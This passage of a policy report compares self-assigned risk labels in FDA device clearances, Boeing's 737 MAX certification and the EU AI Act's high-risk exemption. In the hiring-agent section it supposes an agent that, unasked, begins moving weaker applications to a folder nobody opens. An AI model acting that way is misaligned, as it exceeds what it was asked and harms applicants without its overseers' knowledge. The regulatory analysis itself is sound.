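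A new mesh typically cited one predicate, which on average had been on the market for only 4.5 years. But a new mesh had a median of 33 ancestors over about seven generations, and one had 165. The trees overlapped heavily and together contained only 400 different ancestors, 97% of which descended from six meshes sold before 1976. Mersilene alone had 183 descendants in the network.

The eleven most influential meshes, each with more than 100 descendants, had little evidence behind them. Two predated the 1976 law, and FDA's website had no summary of the evidence for six others. The makers of the remaining three mentioned laboratory tests but gave few or no details, and none presented clinical data.

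Makers had recalled three of the 400 ancestors (less than 1%) because of flaws in design or materials that caused serious harm. The three had been on sale for three to five years before the recalls, long enough to become predicates. Of the 74 new meshes with a known predicate, 12 (16%) descended from at least one of them.

Zargar and Carr didn't check whether those 12 devices had inherited the flaw. A company might have copied the recalled mesh's material and left out the part that failed. The 12 are better treated as devices that someone should examine after a recall. FDA publishes only a device's immediate predicates, so a maker or surgeon who wants a list like this has to compile it. The two researchers propose that the agency publish the full family trees.

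In most cases, nobody outside FDA and the companies can trace a device's claim to safety back through its chain of predicates to the original source. Robles (2021), in *Mapping the Predicate Chain of 510(k) Devices*, used a program to extract predicates from tens of thousands of FDA documents, then tried to trace the 532 orthopaedic devices that the agency cleared in 2020. Robles could identify the immediate predicates of 99% of them, but could follow every branch back two steps for only 79%, three steps for 34% and four steps for 9%. Records from before 1996 rarely include the documents that name a predicate.

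### Recalled predicates and later recalls

Two studies published in January 2023 found that devices with recalled predicates have more recalls themselves, as we would expect if flaws pass down these chains.

In *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations*, Kadakia and colleagues (2023) examined 156 devices that had a Class I recall between 2017 and 2021. A Class I recall is the most serious kind, although a Class I device is the least risky kind. They identified predicates for 127 of the devices, and 56 of those (44%) had a predicate with a Class I recall of its own. Devices whose predicates had Class I recalls were 6.4 times as likely to have a Class I recall later as matched devices whose predicates did not (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4).

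*Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* (Everhart et al., 2023) examined 35,176 devices that FDA cleared from 2003 to 2018. Makers issued Class I recalls, or less serious Class II recalls, for 11.4% of them. Devices that cited three or more predicates with ongoing recalls were 9.3 percentage points more likely to be recalled than devices that cited no such predicates (confidence interval 2.8 to 15.8 points). Fewer than 1% of devices cited three or more.

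The same study is relevant to FDA's abandoned plan to steer companies away from old predicates. It found that recalls were slightly less common when a device's newest predicate was older, perhaps because there was more time to find the older predicate's faults while it was on sale.

Neither study shows that the choice of predicate caused the later recalls. Some types of device, such as those that keep a patient alive, are more likely to have serious recalls whichever predicates they cite, and companies usually compare a device with others of its type. Matching reduces this problem only for differences the researchers could measure. According to Fierce Biotech's *A loophole in the FDA 510(k) clearance program grows family trees*, makers had recalled only about a quarter of the predicates before FDA cleared the next device. A rule against citing recalled predicates would not have helped with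 the rest, which had not yet been recalled.

Recalls are also a poor measure of how well FDA reviewed a device. In *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, which covers 2008 to 2017, the probability of a recall within nine years was 32.0% for devices with premarket approval and 12.6% for those with a clearance. The rate is higher for approved devices because FDA reserves premarket approval, the stricter review, for the riskiest devices, and a fault in a heart valve leads to a recall sooner than a fault in a bandage.

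Eric Henry, who advises device companies at the law firm King & Spalding, raised further objections in Schmitt's *Studies linking recalled 510(k) devices to problematic predicate products are 'warning shot'* (2023). He said that many recalls are small corrections, and that others follow from a change the maker made after clearance, which a descendant may not share. Both points are fair, though the point about small corrections applies less to Kadakia and colleagues, who counted only Class I recalls. Henry also argued that a predicate was safe and effective when the company chose it because it was legally on the market, but the ASR XL's ancestors show why being legally on the market doesn't establish that a device is safe and effective.

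Even so, Henry advised companies to keep watching their predicates, and those predicates' ancestors, after their own device goes on sale. This fits the evidence better than a ban on recalled predicates would. If most recalls of a predicate come after the next device is cleared, it is more useful to review the descendants when the recall happens.

Better testing before sale would not remove the need for such reviews. RAPS's *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* describes a study by Mooghali and colleagues of 193 high-risk devices with premarket approval. Few features of the devices, their clinical studies or their premarket reviews were associated with later recalls.

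### AI-enabled devices

The predicate of an AI-enabled device need not contain any AI. Suppose a company's new program learned to measure hearts from thousands of scans, and its predicate is an older program that follows fixed rules. Both may have the same intended use, but the new one can fail on patients who differ from those in its training data. FDA then has to decide whether that risk raises a new question of safety or one that tests can answer.

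Those tests don't always include patients. MedTech Dive reported on a study by Dai and co-authors of recalls among AI-enabled devices. About 40% of the recalled devices from private companies had no clinical validation, compared with about 78% from larger public companies and 97% from smaller public companies. Dai suspected the 510(k) route was partly responsible. These figures cover only recalled devices, so they don't show how much validation would have reduced recalls.

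Dai suggested that a clearance might expire after five years if the maker had published no clinical data or other proof that the device works in practice. At present a clearance normally lasts until somebody acts to end it, whereas under this proposal a maker that did nothing would lose it.

### How FDA changes a device's class

FDA can move a type of device to a higher or lower class if it has "new information". The agency can start the process itself, or anyone with an interest can petition for it. According to FDA's *Reclassification of Surgical Mesh for Transvaginal Pelvic Organ Prolapse Repair* (2016), the information can come from a new study, or from re-examining old data if medical science has advanced or Congress has given the agency new powers.

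The information has to be valid scientific evidence and public. FDA can't rely on trade secrets or on the contents of a pending application for premarket approval, so it could learn of a danger from a company's confidential file and be unable to use that file to justify a higher class.

Before it issues the final order, FDA has to publish a proposal, convene an expert panel and consider public comments. Until July 2012 it had to write a regulation, which was slower.

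A higher class doesn't by itself force makers of existing devices to apply for approval. FDA must also issue an order requiring applications, and metal-on-metal hips went 28 years without one. For pelvic mesh, FDA issued the reclassification order and the order requiring applications on the same day in 2016.

### Seven years from warning to order

FDA first warned doctors about mesh in October 2008. By then it had received more than 1,000 reports of serious side effects from mesh used for incontinence or prolapse, according to *Management of Mesh Complications after SUI and POP Repair*. In 2011 the agency added that serious complications were not rare. That September its expert panel agreed that the safety of prolapse mesh was not well established, that the mesh might work no better than the patient's own tissue in some repairs, and that it belonged in Class III.

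| Step | Mesh for prolapse | Metal-on-metal hips |
|---|---|---|
| First public warning | October 2008 | September 2008 |
| Expert panel on the class | September 2011 | August 2001 |
| First orders to study patients | January 2012 | May 2011 |
| Proposed order | May 2014 | January 2013 |
| Final order | January 2016 | February 2016 |
| Time from warning to final order | 7 years 3 months | 7 years 5 months |
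| Deadline to apply for approval | July 2018 | May 2016 |

The two lags aren't strictly comparable, because the FDA's mesh warning covered a whole type of device, while the Australian registry's hip warning concerned one model. The length of the lag also depends on the starting point. For mesh, it is about 17 years if counted from ProteGen's withdrawal.

Little of the delay after 2011 was due to a lack of evidence. In its final order on mesh, FDA wrote that it knew of nothing since the panel meeting that would justify a different conclusion. The panel had thus settled the scientific question more than four years before FDA changed the class. About 70 of the roughly 200 public comments on the proposal came from patients or their families, and FDA found no type of harm in them that it had not already considered.

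About 50 comments asked FDA to ban or recall all mesh. FDA refused because a ban requires evidence of an "unreasonable and substantial risk" and a compulsory recall requires a reasonable probability of serious harm or death. With so few good trials, it could show neither. FDA could still move mesh to a higher risk class, because that only required finding that the existing controls could not assure safety and that the risk was potentially unreasonable. If reclassification had also required proof of harm, manufacturers would have benefited from never running a trial.

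Another commenter wanted an exemption for some grafts made from animal or human tissue and submitted 18 publications in support. Six of the publications reported on fewer than 15 patients each. FDA found too little evidence that these grafts were any safer, so it kept them in the new category.

The order covered only mesh that surgeons insert through the vagina to treat prolapse. Mesh for hernias, incontinence and prolapse repair through the abdomen stayed in Class II. This distinction makes sense if the risk depends on where the mesh goes, and it corrects the original mistake of treating the pelvic floor like the abdominal wall.

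Existing products could stay on the market after reclassification, because makers had 30 months to apply for approval. In April 2019 FDA ordered the remaining makers to stop selling mesh for transvaginal prolapse repair, ten and a half years after its first warning.

FDA's order *Effective Date of Requirement for Premarket Approval* (2016) gave makers of metal-on-metal hips 90 days to apply for premarket approval. FDA has approved no metal-on-metal total hip since, though it has approved two devices for hip resurfacing, a different operation. The order could keep unapproved hips off the market, but it came more than five years after DePuy had recalled the ASR worldwide, too late to help patients who already had metal-on-metal implants.

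### Moving a device to a lower class

FDA can lower a device's class when experts have learned enough to write special controls that keep the risk acceptable. If such a device stays in Class III, each maker has to go through a full application to answer questions that a standard test could settle.

In August 2001 an expert panel voted five to two against moving metal-on-metal hips down to Class II. The joints shed much smaller metal particles than other hips did, with unknown effects on patients, and researchers had followed too few patients for too short a time. The panel also found that nobody had shown that laboratory wear tests matched what happened in the body. It identified this weakness seven years before the Australian warning, and the tests later failed to predict the wear.

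Its vote had almost no practical effect. The hips stayed in Class III, and FDA kept clearing them through 510(k). Moving them to Class II would have required the agency to write special controls, so they might have faced stricter checks in the lower class.

Robles traced the predicates of 2020's orthopaedic devices and found that just under 3% of the predicates three steps back had entered the market with premarket approval, before FDA moved their types out of Class III. After such a move, any company can use the device as a predicate, so a mistaken reclassification would affect every device that later passes the comparison.

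## The Boeing 737 MAX: a hazard label that was not revised as the function grew

Boeing expanded a flight-control function on the 737 MAX while the aircraft was still in testing, but did not revise the function's hazard label. Two of the airliners later crashed after the function repeatedly pushed their noses down. The crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killed all 346 people on board.

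Boeing had chosen the label itself. It looked at the label again after making the function more powerful, and kept it.

### Hazard categories

Before the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies an airliner, the maker lists the ways each system can fail and classifies each failure by its effect. The FAA reviews the result. The table gives the probability limits normally used for airliners.

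| Category | Effect of the failure | Limit per flight hour | What the maker has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | No calculation of the probability |
| Major | Less control, less backup or clearly more work | 1 in 100,000 | Show that the failure is remote |
| Hazardous | A large loss of safety, perhaps with a few deaths | 1 in 10 million | Analyse in detail how the failure could arise |
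| Catastrophic | Many deaths, normally with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | The same, and make sure that no single fault can cause it |

The step from major to hazardous matters most here because it adds two analyses that only the top two categories require. AirInsight lists them, quoting findings on the Indonesian crash. The first analysis examines each part and works out what happens if it fails. The second starts from the dangerous outcome and works back to every combination of faults that could produce it.

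A failure's effect also depends on how the crew responds. A fault that only adds to the pilots' workload if they correct it within seconds can destroy the aircraft if they don't. The maker has to make an assumption about how pilots will react, and an optimistic one leads to a lower hazard label and a cheaper design.

### How MCAS grew

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some steep manoeuvres they tended to push its nose up. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this. MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.

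In the first design, MCAS worked only at high speed, in manoeuvres that airline passengers would hardly ever experience, and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Then test pilots found that the MAX also handled badly when it was close to stalling at low speed. On 30 March 2016, a year before certification, Boeing's managers approved a version that worked at low speed too and could move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees, about four times as far. These figures come from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation.

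MCAS relied on a sensor that measures the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The MAX has two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. If that sensor gave a falsely high reading while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS pushed the nose down. Pilots could stop it with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS started again five seconds later.

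Boeing's engineers didn't regard MCAS as new, partly because the company had used an earlier version on a military tanker. That version was much more limited. It took readings from at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser once per activation, and could be overridden by pulling back on the stick.

### What Boeing checked again

Boeing classified an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major". The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) records that pilots reassessed the hazard in a simulator after the March 2016 redesign and that the category didn't change.

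The written safety analysis did not keep up with changes to MCAS. The FAA asked experts from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to examine the certification, and they published their findings as the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). Boeing's analysis covered Revision C of the MCAS requirements, which applied only to high speeds. Revision D added low speeds, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E, but the team found no documented analysis of risks or failures after Revision C. Boeing saw no need for an update because it had decided that high speed was the critical case. That reasoning is less convincing because the low-speed version moved the stabiliser much further.

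Accounts of the simulator tests conflict. Boeing told the NTSB that pilots had assessed an unwanted activation up to the function's maximum authority. According to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, Indonesian investigators noted that Boeing had tested neither repeated activations nor the full 2.5 degrees at low speed.

Boeing's simulator tests left out the alarms because they moved the stabiliser directly instead of feeding MCAS a false sensor reading. On the real flights, the false reading also set off the stick shaker, which warns of a stall, and made the captain's speed and altitude readings disagree with the first officer's. The pilots had to find one fault among several warnings, and the tests didn't measure how long that would take.

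In June 2016 a test pilot found that MCAS was working against attempts to trim the aircraft (to set the stabiliser so that the aircraft flies level without constant force on the controls). An engineer asked whether this was a safety issue. A colleague did not think so, "other than the pilot could fight the MCAS input" and end up far out of trim. Boeing concluded that several activations were no worse than one, because the crew would restore the trim after each. Boeing recorded this reasoning in an email but not in the certification documents. Indonesian investigators later found in a simulator that the control column became too heavy to move after two activations without a response from the crew. MCAS activated more than 20 times on the Indonesian flight.

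A separate Boeing analysis covered combinations of faults across the whole aircraft. For the angle-of-attack sensors, it included only the worst case, in which one sensor stops working and the other gives a false reading. Boeing had already rated this case catastrophic, the highest label, so it didn't update the analysis when it added MCAS. The analysis therefore didn't reflect how much more dangerous MCAS had made a false reading from one sensor, which is much more likely than two failures together.

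Boeing labelled MCAS failures "hazardous" in part of the flight envelope, the range of speeds and manoeuvres an aircraft can fly. It met the limit for that label, 1 in 10 million, partly by assuming that the aircraft would be in the relevant conditions only one-thousandth of the time. Under that assumption, the system itself could fail as often as 1 time in 10,000. The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that the one-in-a-thousand figure comes from guidance for choosing flight tests and wasn't meant for this calculation.

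### A change to an aircraft from 1967

The FAA certified the MAX as a changed version of the 737, which it had first certified in 1967. Under this route, a manufacturer does not have to recertify the entire aircraft. Changed parts, and any parts the changes affect, generally have to meet current rules, while unaffected parts can stay under older ones. A manufacturer can also get an exception where meeting a current rule would be impractical or add little safety. The MAX's certificate listed exceptions to about 40 regulations.

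Each new version of an aircraft starts from what the regulator accepted before, as with chains of predicates in medical devices. The 737 had twelve later versions by the time of the MAX. The FAA had no criteria for deciding when the original design had become too old to support modern safety features.

The rule also didn't require Boeing to reassess the angle-of-attack sensors, because Boeing hadn't changed them and MCAS didn't affect them. But the sensors did affect MCAS, so a false reading that had been a nuisance on the older 737 could now move the stabiliser. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended extending the reassessment to "areas affecting a change", which would have included the sensors.

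### Boeing employees acting for FAA

US law lets the FAA delegate certification work to qualified people outside the agency, including the manufacturer's own employees. At Boeing, these employees check designs and approve documents on the FAA's behalf. They know the aircraft far better than an outsider could, and most aviation authorities delegate in some form, but the arrangement is close to self-labelling because Boeing pays their salaries.

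Boeing's unit for this work had about 1,500 people. The FAA office that supervised it had 45, of whom 24 were engineers. The office assigned two technical staff to each Boeing aircraft programme. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans.

The FAA at first kept the authority to approve the two safety analyses that covered MCAS. In December 2016 it accepted one and delegated its approval to Boeing. In January 2017 it rejected the other because some information needed correcting, but it also delegated approval of the corrected version. It certified the aircraft in March 2017.

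The Joint Authorities Technical Review did not think delegating so much was unsafe in itself. It blamed the FAA's thin staffing and poor knowledge of MCAS, which left the agency unable to judge Boeing's work independently. It also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees. If one of them had a concern, Boeing's procedures required an attempt to settle it inside the company before taking it to the FAA's experts.

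In December 2015 one of these employees asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, but Boeing kept the single-sensor design. In 2013 another had approved a plan to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing function called Speed Trim. According to the meeting notes, the reason was that there might be "greater certification and training impact" if Boeing emphasised that MCAS was new.

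### Assumption, label and information

Boeing's assumption about pilots, its outdated safety analysis, and the FAA's incomplete understanding of MCAS were separate problems with different remedies.

Boeing assumed that a pilot would recognise an unwanted MCAS activation in about one second and respond within another three. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so in those four seconds the stabiliser would move just over 1 degree, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily correct. The original version would have reached its 0.6-degree limit and stopped in just over two seconds, before the pilot was expected to respond. The redesigned version could run for more than nine seconds, so safety depended much more on the pilot's reaction.

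The four-second figure came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which fault to expect. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support it and several that contradicted it. Boeing had contrary evidence too, from a 2012 simulator test in which one of its pilots reacted in about four seconds but another took more than ten and found the result "catastrophic". An engineer then asked whether to rate the failure hazardous, relying on pilots' training and knowledge of MCAS, or catastrophic, since some pilots might not recognise it in time. Two pilots are a tiny sample, and the test involved a steep turn, not normal flight, but the result gave Boeing a reason to run more tests. Boeing repeated the finding in six internal documents from 2015 to 2018 and could find no record of sending any of them to the FAA. The MAX's chief engineer told the committee's staff that he hadn't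 known of the finding when he approved MCAS.

This assumption would have undermined even a prompt review of the label. The pilots who reassessed MCAS in 2016 worked without the alarms that a real sensor failure would cause, and they again rated the hazard "major". Requiring a review after every change is of little use if the reviewers repeat the original test.

The outdated analysis was a different kind of failure. It covered Revision C, but the aircraft flew with Revision E, and a simple rule that the two must match could have caught this. An updated analysis might have kept the same label, but somebody would have had to explain in writing why a fourfold increase in authority made no difference, and others could have challenged that explanation.

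According to Courthouse News, the Transportation Department's inspector general found that FAA's flight-test staff knew about the redesign, but its certification engineers and the people who approved pilot training did not. AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020) adds that Boeing never submitted certification documents describing the change. On the morning the managers approved the redesign, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked FAA to let the company remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed didn't know about the redesign, and the House investigators couldn't establish whether the Boeing pilot did.

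The FAA first analysed MCAS in detail in January 2019, after the Indonesian crash, according to The Columbian's *Inspector General report details how Boeing played down MCAS*. Several FAA certification engineers said this was also the first time they had seen a full picture of how the function worked.

Boeing disputes the charge of concealment. It told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that it had repeatedly informed FAA of the wider speed range, and that FAA staff had watched the expanded MCAS in flight tests. It also argued that its engineers and pilots had considered a faulty sensor and judged that crews could handle it with well-understood techniques. The committee acknowledges that describing MCAS as part of Speed Trim was technically accurate. Its staff found it difficult to tell whether Boeing had meant to deceive or had shown poor judgement.

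An unfinished FAA review found gaps in what Boeing had provided but no breach of the rules. In AJOT's *Ranking Members Graves, Graves Statement*, two senior Republicans on the committee said that FAA had followed its process but that the assumptions behind its decisions should be reexamined. DOT Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes* also finds that FAA and Boeing followed the established process, but says that limitations in the process led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. If so, punishing rule-breakers would not have been enough to prevent the accidents.

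Better information would probably have helped the FAA. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believes that a fully informed FAA would have demanded a special paper on MCAS, and that the paper would likely have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the pilots' main pitch control. But the FAA would also have had to doubt the four-second figure, which came from its own guidance.

### The 2020 reform

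The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020. The redesigned MCAS compares both sensors and no longer activates repeatedly. These changes deal with the first two safety issues that the FAA (2021) lists in its review.

The following month Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers now have to tell the FAA about any system that can change an airliner's flight path without a command from the crew, including how that system can fail. Before the FAA delegates approval of a critical design feature, it has to check the assumptions about human behaviour on which the feature relies. The agency also has to approve each company employee who acts on its behalf, and it can fine companies that put pressure on those employees.

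For changes to older types, the Act required FAA to write rules that trigger reclassification. A maker has to assess each significant design change using realistic reaction times, update the assessment after every later significant change, and give FAA the data and assumptions. FAA now decides which changes are significant, instead of the maker, but it can only judge changes it knows about, so the trigger depends on the new duty to disclose.

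There is little evidence yet on whether hazard labels have become more accurate. In February 2024 an expert panel set up under the Act reported that Boeing's reorganisation of its delegated unit had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but not removed them, because managers could still influence employees' pay and their ranking for layoffs. In August 2024 the FAA updated its main rule on safety assessments, a change that an advisory group had recommended in 2001. A door panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in January 2024 because bolts were missing, so that accident doesn't show whether the new labelling rules work.

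## The EU AI Act: providers who judge their own system not high-risk

Boeing chose the hazard label for MCAS, but the FAA still had to certify the aircraft before airlines could fly it. Under the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, a company can decide that its own system isn't high-risk and start selling it without anyone else's approval. In the Act, a provider is the company that puts a system on the market, and a deployer is an organisation that uses it.

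Most of the rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The duties for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, moved the date to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The exemption described below also starts on the new date, so there are no figures yet on how often providers use it or get it wrong.

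### Labels based on use

Article 6 gives two ways for a system to become high-risk. The first concerns products that must pass an assessment by an outside body under other EU safety laws. AI is high-risk if it is such a product or a safety component of one. The duties for these systems start on 2 August 2028.

The second way covers stand-alone systems and depends on their purpose. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as benefits and credit, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Only the listed uses count. For example, the employment entry includes software that screens job applicants but not software that advertises a company as a pleasant place to work.

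Annex III therefore classifies systems very differently from the way developers tier agents' actions. An agent that permanently deletes a company's files would be in Younesi's top tier, R3, but file management isn't a use listed in Annex III. An agent that only reads and scores job applications changes nothing on the computer, but it is high-risk under the Act because it affects who gets a job.

A provider may still sell a system labelled high-risk, but must manage its risks, check its data, write technical documentation, build in logging and human oversight, and show before the sale that the system meets the requirements.

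The label depends on the system's "intended purpose", which the Act defines as the use the provider intends, as described in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. The provider therefore writes the documents that everyone else has to use to work out the label.

Article 6(5) required the European Commission to publish guidelines on classifying high-risk systems by 2 February 2026. It published a draft on 19 May, *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), and took comments until 23 July. The draft appears not to have been finalised. In September the Commission's help desk for the Act still described formal adoption as a future step (*Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*). Secure Privacy, a compliance company, reports that the Commission promised a final version by the end of 2026. Even the final version won't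 be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act.

In the draft, the European Commission rejects providers' likely argument that a system isn't high-risk because a person makes the final decision. Adding a human reviewer doesn't change the system's purpose, so it can't by itself lower the risk label. The Commission seems right, given how rarely Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands.

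### Four grounds for an exemption

Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a system whose use is listed in Annex III if the system meets one of four conditions. The draft illustrates these conditions with examples.

| Ground | The Commission would exempt | The Commission would not exempt |
|---|---|---|
| (a) A narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Marking an applicant's documents as "useful" or "less useful" |
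| (b) Improving the result of a finished human activity | Flagging contradictions in finished work | Checking a person's decision and giving a substantially different one |
| (c) Detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Finding inconsistencies in a teacher's grading | Working out criteria from past decisions and proposing a new result |
| (d) Preparing for an assessment | Showing a benefits official the relevant legal provisions | Recommending a decision on the claim |

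One ground is enough, and the provider doesn't have to show separately that the system is safe. The Commission accepts that some risk may remain, but it wants the grounds read narrowly and applied only to systems that do not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The law firm Osborne Clarke's note *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) suggests this reading is narrower than many providers expect.

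The grounds measure how much the system contributes to a decision, which isn't the same as how much harm a mistake would do. The Commission would exempt a tool that looks up whether an applicant for a legal job is a member of the bar and returns "confirmed" or "not confirmed". The task is narrow and factual, and staff are supposed to follow up any problem. If they don't, a lawyer could miss out on the job because of a wrong "not confirmed".

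A provider can't use any of the four grounds for a system that profiles people. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as performance at work, health, reliability or behaviour. Grouping people by age or height isn't necessarily profiling if nobody uses the groups to draw conclusions about them. A tool that looks for departures from a company's past hiring decisions could qualify under ground (c), but not if it also evaluates the recruiters who made those decisions.

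This rule stops a provider from describing a scoring tool as only preparation for a human decision. A tool that predicts how well someone will do a job is profiling that person, even if that description is accurate.

### What the provider must do, and what an authority can do

Before the system goes on sale, the provider has to write down its assessment. According to the draft, the document should cover four points:

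1. what the system is for
2. why that use falls under Annex III
3. which of the four grounds applies, and why
4. why the system doesn't profile anyone

The provider keeps the document ready in case an authority asks for it, and registers the system in an EU database. The Commission encourages buyers to check the database.

No authority has to approve the assessment. Under Article 80, a market surveillance authority, which checks products already on sale, can evaluate the system later. If it concludes that the system is high-risk, it can order the provider to meet the high-risk requirements and take corrective action. It can also fine the provider if it finds that the provider labelled the system as not high-risk to avoid the rules. Article 99 generally limits fines for breaches of a provider's duties to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower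 for small and medium-sized companies.

The penalty for mislabelling therefore depends on motive, which is hard to prove, as the congressional investigation of Boeing showed. A provider that has written a plausible assessment can say it made an honest mistake. But the assessment also commits the provider to a description of the system that an authority can compare with the product.

Suppose a company with a turnover of €20 million would have to spend €200,000 to meet the high-risk requirements. The largest possible fine is €600,000. If the authority catches the company mislabelling on purpose, the company pays the fine and still has to meet the requirements, at a total cost of €800,000. On these figures, mislabelling is cheaper on average if the chance of being caught and fined is less than one in four. The calculation leaves out damage to the company's reputation, but it also assumes the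 maximum fine every time.

The Commission's AI Office, rather than a national authority, is usually in charge when the same company or corporate group makes both the general-purpose model and the system built on it. So the AI Office would supervise a hiring agent sold by a large model developer, while a national authority would supervise a similar agent that a start-up built on someone else's model. The AI Office can inspect premises and order a company to give it access to a system. If a national authority suspects a breach by a company under the AI Office's supervision, it can ask the AI Office to act, and the Office must answer within four months.

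### The dispute over registration

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to end the registration of exempted systems. It argued that these systems pose no significant risk, so registering them was a disproportionate burden. Providers would still have had to document their assessment and show it to an authority on request.

Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, both wanted to keep registration, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*. The final Regulation keeps it. In its preamble, they call registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability" but agree that the form should be shorter.

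The main weakness in the Commission's argument is that the Commission assumes an exempted system really is low-risk. That is only the provider's opinion, and registration exists partly so that others can check it. An authority's right to request an assessment is also of little use if the authority doesn't know the system exists. The Commission has a better case on administrative burden, since a provider with many small tools would have to register each one, although filling in a short form takes little work compared with making the assessment.

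Under the amendment, providers no longer have to summarize on the form why the system qualifies for the exemption, or list the member states where they sell it. They must still name the system, describe its purpose and state which of the four grounds they rely on.

A journalist or a rejected job applicant may therefore learn that a company considers its hiring tool "preparatory", but not why. Authorities can still ask for the full reasoning, one provider at a time. Without the list of countries, a national authority will also find it harder to tell which registered systems are on sale in its own market.

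### A sorting agent that begins to rank

A company might sell an agent that reads job applicants' CVs, extracts their degrees and past jobs, and files them in a database that recruiters can search. The European Commission's draft gives almost exactly this product as an example of an exempt system. It calls the work a narrow procedural task but cites ground (d), which covers preparatory tasks. The system would be exempt on either ground, but the mistake suggests that the two are easy to confuse.

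The company writes its assessment and registers the agent. A year later, the agent is scoring applicants, showing recruiters the ten best and sending rejections to the rest. It is now plainly high-risk. The draft treats several tools that score or rank applicants as high-risk, even if recruiters can override the result. If the agent's scores predict how well applicants would do the job, it is also profiling them, and no exemption is possible.

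Which provision catches the change, and who has to notice it, depends on how the change happened.

If the provider added ranking in an update, Article 6 applies to the new version, and the provider has to recognise that the system's purpose has changed. But the draft places the assessment before a system goes on sale and sets no date for repeating it. The change may also be gradual: the agent might first highlight the skills named in the job advertisement, then count them, then sort applicants by the count. No single update would look like the launch of a ranking tool, and a provider that compared each version only with the previous one could miss the change, as FDA can with a chain of medical devices.

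If the employer told the agent to rank applicants, Article 25 applies, and a deployer that changes an exempt system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's obligations. Changing the purpose of older software would have required a programming project, but changing an agent's purpose may take only one sentence in its instructions. A recruiter who adds "reject anyone who looks unsuitable" could make the employer legally responsible for documenting and testing a system it didn't build.

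The original provider then has to give the employer technical documentation, information about known limitations, and access for testing. The 2026 amendments spell out this duty and add fines for breaking it. But the duty doesn't apply if the provider clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. Sellers of exempt tools have good reason to include such a clause, and an employer whose supplier did so would have a provider's obligations without the information needed to meet them. Ignoring the change would be easier for that employer than complying. Results have already been measured for New York City's hiring law, which leaves a similar judgement to employers.

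The change might also happen without anyone deciding on it. A recruiter might ask the agent to help get through applications faster, and the agent might start moving the weaker ones to a folder that nobody opens. A new version of the underlying model could have the same effect. Article 25 covers someone who modifies a system's intended purpose, and here nobody has clearly done that. An authority could argue that the ranking was foreseeable and that the provider had described the agent too loosely. But the label depends on the intended purpose, so the agent's behaviour alone might not be enough to make the system high-risk.

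In this third case, the exemption also removes most of the ways someone would find out that an agent has outgrown its label. The Act's duties to keep logs, monitor a system in use and tell applicants about it apply only to high-risk systems, so the provider of an exempt agent doesn't need a plan for monitoring it after the sale. Rejected applicants may not know that software was involved, so they are unlikely to complain to an authority.

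### Splitting the work between agents

A provider could also try to avoid the high-risk label by splitting the ranking among several components. One agent would extract applicants' skills, a second would count how many match the vacancy, and a third would sort a list of numbers. Each task sounds narrow and procedural when described separately.

Under the draft, if several AI systems together materially influence a decision about a person, the Commission treats the combination as one system, and the exemptions for its parts no longer apply. The draft mentions agents that work through linked actions as an example. This rule handles splitting better than most labellers of individual tool calls do, because it starts from the combined result.

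Two passages in the draft differ on how far the rule goes. Under the first, linked agents count as a single high-risk system only if together they serve a high-risk purpose. Under the second, a component can't be exempt if it is part of a complex interconnected system "such as agentic AI systems", with no condition about purpose. Read literally, the second passage would deny the exemption to an agent that only schedules interviews, if it works alongside other agents. The Commission probably didn't mean that, since it exempts interview scheduling elsewhere in the draft.

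The rule also leaves open who must do the assessment if the three agents come from three companies and the employer connects them. Under Article 25, it seems most likely to be the employer, because only the employer knows that the combination exists. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on that article.

### An agent that can do almost anything

Classifying a system by its intended purpose works well when the system has one job. But a general-purpose agent that can read files, browse the web and send email might plan a holiday and then screen job applicants, and its provider may have had neither task in mind.

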